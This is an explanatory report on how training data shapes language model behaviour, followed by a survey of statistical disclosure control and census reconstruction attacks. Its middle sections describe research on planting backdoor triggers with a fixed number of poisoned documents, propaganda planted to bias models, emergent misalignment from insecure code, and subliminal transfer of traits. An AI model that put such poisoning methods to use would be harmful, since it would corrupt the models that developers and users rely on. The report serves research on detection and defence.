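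Further training on harmless material has mixed effects. In the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions made models revert towards their behaviour before post-training. In the later version, which used about six times as much fine-tuning data, the models did not revert. Minder and colleagues found that 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all their models, but the models trained with early comments still held them more strongly than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, but mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored it.

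Pretraining text about AI is not known to protect models against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, regardless of what their pretraining data said about AI. O'Brien, one of the researchers, has since reported modestly positive results from a new method, which is not yet ready for use.

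Training near the end can provide some protection against harmful fine-tuning, so durable behaviour does not have to come from pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits. After harmful fine-tuning, scores on three broad alignment tests fell by 0.27 to 0.46 for the earlier version and by 0.07 to 0.16 for the later one. Reinforcement learning of any kind might have had this effect, since the comparison did not include a model that received the same amount of it for other purposes.

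The least certain point is whether the effects of pretraining text survive reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues tested this. In OpenAI's experiments, the differences between models trained on aligned documents and models trained on misaligned ones were mostly absent after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents and stories lasted, and behaviour kept improving. The results may differ because Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents had taught, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

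## When does a small part of the corpus matter more than its share?

A small part of a corpus can strongly influence a model's answers on a subject if it supplies much of the text on that subject or contains a pattern that appears nowhere else. In both cases, its share of the corpus understates its influence. Fine-tuning experiments also show that models can acquire dispositions from text that seems fine to both people and filters.

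### Measuring source concentration

If four sources supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a corpus, the top two supply 70%. The sum of the squared shares, known as the Herfindahl index, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 3.3, the number of equal-sized sources that would have the same index. Statistical agencies apply similar measures, known as dominance rules, to single cells of a table.

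The index depends on what counts as a source. Suppose one publisher supplies 10% of the corpus through 10,000 websites, each with 0.001% of the text. The publisher adds 0.01 to the index if it is counted as one source, but only 0.000001 if each site is counted separately. A list of the largest domains would probably miss it too.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, discusses the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's main aim was apparently to get into training data rather than to reach human readers. The model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their corpus and knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so.

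A single source usually supplies only a small share of a web corpus. Even Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. But a corpus with millions of sources can still depend on very few of them for a particular language or subject.

### State media in small languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured this kind of dependence for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They searched FineWeb, an open English corpus, and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the outlets' web addresses. They used a database that rates each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or government-controlled, like Russia's RT. The table shows the results for six languages.

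| Language | Pages from state media | Government-controlled outlets' part of these |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media supply only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones, because both languages have so much other web text. The figures for Nynorsk and Serbian are similar, but they don't show that the state media pages in Nynorsk come from an independent broadcaster, while those in Serbian come almost entirely from controlled outlets.

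State media's share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, while the proportion of those state media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose slightly, from 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent outlets' share fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the most recent shift to publishers, most of them independent, blocking web crawlers.

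The analysis used the outlets' 2025 ratings for every year, although the database had only just reclassified the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share from controlled outlets still rises from 33% to 82%.

### Chinese state media and models' answers

Counting web addresses misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the text itself. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, the multilingual corpus that Sahu and colleagues sampled, for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

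About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That is about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia supplied. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a search limited to those sites would have found matches in about 0.2% of the Chinese part. Li and colleagues, who did use a list of sites, also found 0.2% for Chinese. The agreement may be partly luck, since the corpora and the lists differ, but it suggests that counting by site could understate the reach of state text by a factor of about eight.

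State text is also much more common in documents on political subjects. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate of 1.64%. Training moves a model towards conditional frequencies, so for a question about the Party's leaders, the rate among documents on that subject should matter more than the overall rate.

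To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original corpus contained little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same English post-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

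All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The scripted and unscripted news covered the same topics, so subject matter cannot explain the difference between them. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

The articles came at the end of pretraining and made up a large part of the model's Chinese training text. In a large Chinese corpus, 6,400 articles would probably have a much smaller effect, but CulturaX contains about 500 times as many matching documents.

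The evidence from commercial models is less direct, because their corpora are secret. When the researchers gave several of these models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. This suggests that the text was in their training data. Nine research assistants also compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt about half the time.

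The study then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more a model's answers in that language tended to favour its government, relative to the answers in English. Newer models show the same pattern. But a government that controls the press may also discourage private citizens from criticising it online, and post-training may differ between languages. The country comparison therefore fits the state-media explanation without proving it, and the experiment with Llama 2 remains the stronger evidence that the text itself has an effect.

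### Number against share

Propagandists can also plant text on other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that text planted in public comments could reach a training corpus through about 0.13% of crawled web pages. They note that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of a finished corpus. The estimate also comes from a simulation, which may leave out defences that real websites use.

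A very small share of the corpus can be enough to change a model's behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on corpora that contained planted documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. It reports that 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not enough at any.

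Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share when they trained the model to switch from English to German, and when they were planted in a fine-tuning dataset.

The nurse example helps explain why. The phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so gibberish follows it every time, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The model only needs enough examples to learn this pattern. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

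Graf and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, although they fixed the share of planted text rather than the number of documents. The planted text favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more planted text for a larger model. The table shows how much more often base models trained with planted text favoured the promoted rival than models of the same size trained without it. The token counts are approximate.

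| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training text | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Models trained on about the same number of planted tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when those tokens' share of the corpus differed tenfold. The effect levelled off at about 20 points.

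Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. With a planted share of 0.1%, the effect fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion parameters). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the switch to German. Anthropic cautions that the 250-document result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, since earlier work found it harder to plant behaviour such as bypassing safety guardrails.

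The number of planted documents should matter less when they compete with other text on the same subject. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault on the points in question, but millions mention the Chinese government, so 250 articles praising it would barely change the balance. A propagandist would have to supply a noticeable fraction of the text on that subject, which is far easier in Uyghur than in English.

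Ordinary summaries cannot show planted text on this scale. In a table that gives shares to two decimal places, as Olmo 3's does for Wikipedia, 0.00016% would appear as 0.00%. A random sample of 10,000 documents from a corpus of a billion would have only a 0.25% chance of including any of 250 planted ones.

### Same content, different models

A more detailed table could in principle solve that problem, but some differences between datasets would not appear in any table of their content. If two datasets have the same summary but produce models that behave differently, the summary is not enough to predict that behaviour. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning both provide such pairs. The evidence for both comes from fine-tuning on thousands of examples of a single kind, and the effects could be much weaker in a mixed corpus of trillions of tokens.

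Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

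Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example for teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself. A table of topics, programming languages and rates of insecure code would be the same for both datasets. In this case, a finer content label that took the user's request into account would be enough to tell them apart.

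Finer labels would not help with subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. In the main experiment of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then used what was left to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

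More serious traits can spread in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, about 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. The researchers had first removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Showing a model the owl teacher's numbers in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect.

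Cloud and colleagues proved that this can happen in any neural network if the teacher and student start from the same parameters. The idea is easiest to follow when the student minimises its squared difference from the teacher. Suppose that acquiring a trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step d. Its outputs on any text then change by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how much each output changes with each parameter. To imitate those outputs, the student moves its own parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is

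d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student towards the teacher's new parameters, or at worst at right angles to that direction. The proof covers only a single small step.

The theory and the original experiments suggested that the teacher and student must start from the same or a closely matched base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many combinations of teacher, student and training settings, and found weaker transfer when the bases were not closely matched. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control model did, and the typical increase among those students.

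| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also tested which property of the numbers carries the trait. They built new sequences by drawing each number independently, at the same frequency as in the teacher's text. These sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect in three versions of a small Pythia model and 5 to 36% in four larger OLMo models. Part of the hidden signal is therefore the frequency of each number, which is a simple corpus statistic, but an auditor would have to know which frequencies lead a particular model to like owls.

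Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by adding small matrices to a model and training only those. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it was tested with the same system prompt it was trained with (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With no system prompt, the rate was 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

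If Nief and colleagues are right, the effect should matter little in pretraining, which changes every parameter. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained every parameter, but their model had only 160 million. A pretraining corpus also mixes the output of many models with human writing, which may dilute any one model's signal. The risk seems greatest when developers train a new model on a lot of text from a closely related one.

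### Measuring a model's response to the data

Since the same data can affect different models differently, a useful statistic may have to take the model into account. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the effects of fine-tuning from a model's internal response to the data. They run each of n training examples through the model without changing its parameters, record the activations at the last token, and average them:

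h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

They then ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations a as it answers:

a ← a + α × h

The number α sets the strength. The method is similar to steering with a persona vector, but the direction comes from a dataset instead of a contrast between two characters. The table shows the predicted rate for each target and how often Qwen3-14B named that target before and after fine-tuning on data that appeared unrelated to it.

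| Target | Before | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Neither a keyword search nor a review of the data by GPT-4o detected any of these effects. The new method's predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, its prediction was in the right direction but far too low. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate collapsed.

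Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best prediction for each case. A developer who did not yet know the outcome would have to choose α in advance, and the choice matters a great deal. In one test with four examples from the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 17.6% when α was 2 and zero when it was 3.

The method also could not distinguish secure from insecure code. Fine-tuning raised the model's rate of unsafe responses from 40.8% to 47.9% with secure code and to 45.4% with insecure code, while the method predicted 45.1% and 44.9%. The method's main advantage is that it needs less computing time, about 450 seconds per prediction compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. The datasets used for the table consisted entirely of biased examples, and an average over a mixed corpus could easily hide a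 small biased part.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This provides some independent support for looking inside the model.

Persona vectors allow a more targeted kind of screening. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compare each answer y in a training set with the answer y′ that the model itself gives to the same prompt. They measure how far the two differ along the vector v for a trait:

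score = average of [a(y) − a(y′)] · v / ‖v‖

a(y) is the model's average activation over the answer. If the training answers average 3.1 along the direction for sycophancy and the model's own answers average 1.9 (invented figures), the score is 1.2, and fine-tuning should make the model more sycophantic. The model's own answers are the baseline because some prompts would get a flattering reply from any model. Chen and colleagues report that the method can flag whole datasets and single examples that would change a model's character in unwanted ways.

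According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract a persona vector from a description of the trait alone. A developer could therefore screen data for many traits, but only those that someone has thought to describe, so a developer screening for sycophancy and malice would not be checking for a fondness for owls.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest detecting hidden signals through gradients, the parameter changes that a text would cause in training. They used steering to give teacher models a trait and found that the gradients of the data those models generated correlated with the steering vector. An auditor who suspected a particular trait could look for this correlation, but would need a vector for that trait.

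All these methods also need a model similar to the one that will be trained on the data. This is easy before fine-tuning, because the model already exists. A developer about to pretrain from scratch would have to use an older model or wait for an early checkpoint, and the results might not carry over to the finished model.

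## How do statistical agencies publish totals without exposing records?

Statistical agencies promise confidentiality to the people and companies that fill in their forms, then publish tables calculated from the answers. Published totals can reveal individual answers, and so can any summary of confidential records, including a summary of a training corpus. Agencies reduce this risk with methods called disclosure control, all of which make the tables less detailed or less accurate.

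### How a table reveals a record

Identity disclosure happens when someone can tell which person a figure refers to. If a table shows one widow under 25 in a village, her neighbours know who she is. Attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a new fact about a person, even without singling anyone out. If a table shows that all 12 men aged 30 to 34 in the village are unemployed, anyone who knows one of them learns that he has no job.

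Two tables that are each safe alone can also reveal a record when combined. Suppose one table counts 47 people with HIV in a district, and another counts 46 in the same district excluding one village. Subtraction shows that one person in that village has HIV. An agency therefore has to check each new table against everything it has already published.

### Which figures are unsafe

For counts of people, agencies usually set a minimum cell count and do not publish any cell with fewer than, say, 3, 5 or 10 people. This rule would not protect the 12 unemployed men, so agencies also look for groups whose members all fall into one cell.

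In business tables, the number of companies in a cell is a poor guide to whether it is safe to publish, because one company can supply nearly the whole total. Under a dominance rule, a cell is unsafe if its n largest contributors supply more than k percent of the total. Under the p% rule, a cell is unsafe if one contributor could estimate another's figure to within p percent. The second-largest company poses the greatest risk because it can subtract its own figure from the total to estimate the largest company's.

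Suppose four mining companies have turnovers of 900, 80, 15 and 5 million, so the published total is 1,000. The second company subtracts its 80 and estimates the largest at 920. That is only 20 too high, or 2.2%. With x₁ and x₂ as the two largest contributions, a cell fails the rule if

total − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

For p = 10, the left side is 20 and the right side is 90, so the cell fails.

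The two rules can give different results. If three companies contribute 500, 480 and 20, the largest supplies only half of the total, so the cell passes a dominance rule with n = 1 and k = 75. But the second company could subtract its own 480 from the total and estimate the largest contribution at 520, which is within 4% of the true value, so the cell fails the p% rule at p = 10. Agencies often keep their values of p and k secret, because a reader who knows them can narrow down the figures behind a cell.

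### Suppression

An agency can withhold an unsafe figure, a practice called primary suppression. In the table, a is the example's mining total of 1,000.

| Region | Mining | Farming | Retail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | a | b | 600 | 2,000 |
| South | c | d | 700 | 1,500 |
| East | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 4,500 |

If the agency withheld only a and published b as 400, anyone could calculate 2,000 − 400 − 600 = 1,000. So it also has to withhold some safe figures, which is called secondary suppression. Here it withholds b, c and d, whose true values are 400, 300 and 500. Readers can still work out that a + b = 1,400, a + c = 1,300 and c + d = 800. Since no figure can be negative, a could be anything from 500 to 1,300.

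That range is wide enough to protect the largest company, but only as long as nobody learns any of the four figures. If a trade association announces that southern farms turned over 500 million, then c must be 300 and a must be 1,000. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe suppression as brittle for this reason in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. Suppression works against an attacker who knows only the published table, but it can fail completely if the attacker knows slightly more.

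### Rounding and the cell-key method

Agencies can also round every figure slightly instead of removing a few. In random rounding to base 3, which New Zealand's statistical agency uses, a count of 7 becomes 6 with probability 2/3 and 9 with probability 1/3, so the average result is still 7. Rounded cells may no longer add up to their rounded total. A variant called controlled rounding chooses whether to round each cell up or down so that they do.

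Random changes create a new problem if users can request their own tables. Someone could request the same count many times and average the results. The cell-key method, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics developed, prevents this by always making the same change to the same group of people:

1. The agency gives every record a permanent random number, for example from 0 to 255.
2. For each cell, a program adds up the numbers of the records in it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. This is the cell key.
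3. A fixed lookup table gives the change for each combination of count and cell key.

If three people have the numbers 200, 100 and 57, the sum is 357 and the cell key is 101. The adjustment in the lookup table might be +1, so the agency would publish 4 instead of 3 wherever those three people form a cell. Subtraction also becomes unreliable, since the agency may have changed either of the two HIV counts.

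The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used this method for the 2021 census of England and Wales, so a count of four might become three or five. Before making any tables, the ONS also exchanged the locations of similar households, a technique called record swapping. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, recommended the same combination to member countries for their 2021 censuses but did not require it.

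### Research centres and synthetic data

When research needs individual records, agencies let approved researchers analyse them in a secure facility or over a secure connection, and staff check the results before releasing them. The United States has Federal Statistical Research Data Centers for this, with their own handbook, the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023). The ONS and Eurostat offer similar access. Researchers can work with accurate records this way, but only a limited number of people can get access, and the checks require staff.

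An agency can also publish synthetic data, which it generates from a statistical model fitted to the real records. Synthetic records reproduce only the patterns that the model captured, and a model that fits too closely can reproduce real people's records. The Census Bureau has therefore let researchers develop their analyses on a synthetic version of one of its income surveys, after which the Bureau ran the finished programs on the real records.

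### Rebuilding records from totals

Agencies long assumed that publishing only totals gave people's records strong protection. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that enough accurate totals reveal almost the whole database. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have a secret value of 0 or 1. If the total is 1 for Ann and Ben, 1 for Ben and Cara, and 2 for Ann and Cara, then Ann and Cara must each have a 1 and Ben must have a 0.

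Adding small errors to published totals does not stop an attacker from reconstructing the records. If the data cover n people and the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker who gets totals for enough different groups can recover nearly every person's value. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so totals that are off by two or three people give no real protection.

The US Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from the published tables of its 2010 census. It had protected that census by swapping households, then published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) treated each count in 34 of the tables as an equation and used a program to search for a set of records that satisfied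 all the equations.

Census tables for a block of 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama, show one man aged 67 to 69, four White residents, one White man aged 67 to 69, and no Hispanic residents. Together with the block's other counts, these figures fit only one set of 16 records. A neighbour who knows the man's age and sex can therefore learn his recorded race. Abowd, Adams and colleagues use race and ethnicity as an illustration, and note that other census tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted.

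For 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fits the tables. Nationally, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched a confidential census response on block, sex, age range, race and ethnicity. The match rate fell to 46.6% when exact age replaced age range, because the block tables list single years of age only up to 21.

The researchers attached names to the rebuilt records by linking them by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010. They linked 166 million people, and for 68 million of them (41.2%), the combined details matched the person's census response. An earlier version of the test produced the figure that became well known in the public debate, 52 million people or 17% of the population.

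### The dispute over the threat

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the Bureau had run the equivalent of a clinical trial without a control group. They argued that chance alone would produce most of the matches. Abowd, Adams and colleagues reply that the demographers' simulation inflated its match rate by letting one record match many people. But Abowd and colleagues' own comparison supports the demographers' main point, because an attacker who guessed the most common race and ethnicity in each block would have been right for 45.9% of the linked people, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction.

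The Bureau responds that the national average is the wrong measure. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020, so a stranger can guess a resident's race with great confidence. The guess would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the form, so it doesn't count as a breach. A breach occurs when an attacker could learn something only because the person's own answer is in the tables.

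Abowd, Adams and colleagues therefore looked at people who differ from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, are the only resident of their sex and age range, and live in a block where only one set of records fits. When the reconstruction found a link for someone in this group, it was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right about 3% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right about 21% of the time.

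This shows that the tables leaked real answers, though for far fewer people than the early headlines suggested. The attack correctly exposed 2.3 million of the group's 3.4 million members if the attacker already had everyone's name, address, sex and age exactly as the census recorded them. With the commercial data, it exposed 560,000, or about 0.2% of the population.

Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*: a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each assigns different identities. The later test largely resolves this for age ranges, since any two solutions can differ in at most 20.1% of records nationwide. For exact ages, many solutions still fit the tables. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) suggests that the Bureau turned to grouped ages because exact ones were so hard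 to recover. Still, an age range can often single someone out in a small block.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an agency publishes. The agency adds random noise to its figures, and the limit applies whatever else an attacker knows. Formally, a random method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all databases x and x′ that differ in one record, and for every set E of possible results,

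P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ allows a tiny departure from the limit, and is zero in the strictest version.

Suppose δ is zero and an attacker knows every record except yours, which is equally likely to contain a yes or a no. After seeing the published figures, the attacker can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain of your answer. That is 62% for ε = 0.5, but 99.3% for ε = 5.

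The simplest way to meet the limit is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number u drawn with probability density

f(u) = (ε / 2Δ) × exp(−ε|u| / Δ)

Δ is the most that one record can change the figure, which is 1 for a count. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, or 2 people if ε is 0.5. Suppose the true count is 10 if you answer "yes" and 9 if you don't. A published value of 12 is then e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if you answer "yes", and no published value gives a larger ratio. The average size of the noise is the same for a village and a city, so an error of 2 matters a great deal in a count of 10 but hardly at all in a count of 100,000.

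Privacy loss adds up over releases. According to *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (Gong, 2020), two releases with losses of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Ten counts of the same people at ε = 0.5 each therefore have a combined loss of up to 5. To keep the total at 0.5, an agency would have to give each count 0.05, which raises the average noise from 2 people to 20. An agency can fix a total in advance, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among its tables. Suppression and swapping have no comparable way of adding up the risk.

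### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for a product called OnTheMap, and adopted it for the 2020 census. For the census, a program called the TopDown Algorithm adds noise to counts for the nation and for each smaller area down to the block. It then works down from the national figures, adjusting the noisy counts so that none is negative and the smaller areas add up to the larger ones. The Bureau left some figures exact, including each state's total population.

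The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, and the Bureau measured privacy loss with a related quantity, ρ. Publishing one count with noise of variance σ² adds ρ = 1/(2σ²) to the total privacy loss. Dividing a fixed total equally among 100 counts therefore makes the noise in each count only 10 times larger, whereas the basic rule for Laplace noise would make it 100 times larger. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues found that the change to Gaussian noise substantially improved accuracy.

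The budget for the tables used to draw voting districts was ρ = 2.63, which the Bureau announced as ε = 19.61 with a δ of one in ten billion. The data on people accounted for 17.14 of that ε. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal limit alone would let an attacker become almost certain of someone's answer. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues caution that a single pair of ε and δ is an incomplete summary, because each ρ corresponds to a range of pairs.

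Tests of actual attacks show more about protection at this budget. Abowd, Adams and colleagues protected the 2010 records in several ways, using the settings the Bureau later chose for its more detailed 2020 tables, and repeated their attack on each version. The last column covers attacks on the vulnerable group described above by an attacker who has accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages.

| Protection | Rebuilt records that match the census | Correct inferences about the vulnerable group |
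|---|---|---|
| 2010 system | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Against the 2020 system, the attack did about as well as guessing in proportion to the block's population, which was right 20.2% of the time. The Bureau's own staff ran the comparison, and attackers may find better methods, but the attack was much less accurate against the 2020 system than against even very heavy swapping.

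The same figures show why users of small-area data complained. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8.0% of the records from the 2020 system matched the census, compared with 76.0% in blocks of 1,000 or more. The noise that stops attackers also makes the data for a single small block nearly useless to demographers. Errors partly cancel when users combine many blocks, so the harm depends on how the data are used.

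The most disputed effect of the noise is on voting districts. Using a trial version of the data, Kenny and colleagues argued in 2021 that the noise prevented states from drawing districts as equal in population as courts require and distorted counts in racially and politically mixed areas. The Bureau raised the privacy-loss budget before the final release, which reduced the noise. *Census TopDown* (2022), an independent study based mainly on reconstructed data for Texas, found that states could still draw balanced districts and detect racially polarised voting.

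### Publishing the noise mechanism

An agency can publish exactly how it generates differentially private noise, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret. It cannot do the same with swapping, because the details would help an attacker undo the swaps. Gong argues that this openness matters as much for analysis as for privacy, since analysts who ignore the noise can get biased results even in very large samples.

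Suppose an analyst estimates how strongly y rises with x across many areas, using noisy counts for both. If V is the true variance of x and σ² the variance of its noise, the estimated slope will tend towards

true slope × V / (V + σ²)

In Gong's example, the true slope is 4 and V is 10. Laplace noise with ε = 0.25 has a variance of 2 / 0.25², or 32, so a large sample would give a slope of 4 × 10/42, or about 0.95. An analyst who knows the noise variance can subtract 32 from the observed variance of 42 to get V, then multiply the slope by 42/10 to recover 4. The corrected estimate is less certain than one from the original data, but it is not biased.

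This correction does not apply neatly to the 2020 tables, because the Bureau forced the counts to be non-negative and to add up to exact state totals, which changed the noise in ways that are hard to describe. Gong considers such adjustments a threat to transparency. In 2023 the Bureau also released the unadjusted noisy counts, which suit analysts better, though some of them are negative.

### The ban of June 2026

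The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, has since banned noise infusion in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding or wider categories, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data, and attributes it to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

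According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), the Bureau's leaders told statisticians in August that random rounding remains legal because it leaves the underlying records intact. Synthetic data is also still allowed for testing programs, provided it is not the final product. The leaders added that the law still forbids publishing anything that would let someone identify people by reconstruction. The order does not cover papers from the research data centres, and more researchers may now need those centres, although smaller institutions worry about cost and delays.

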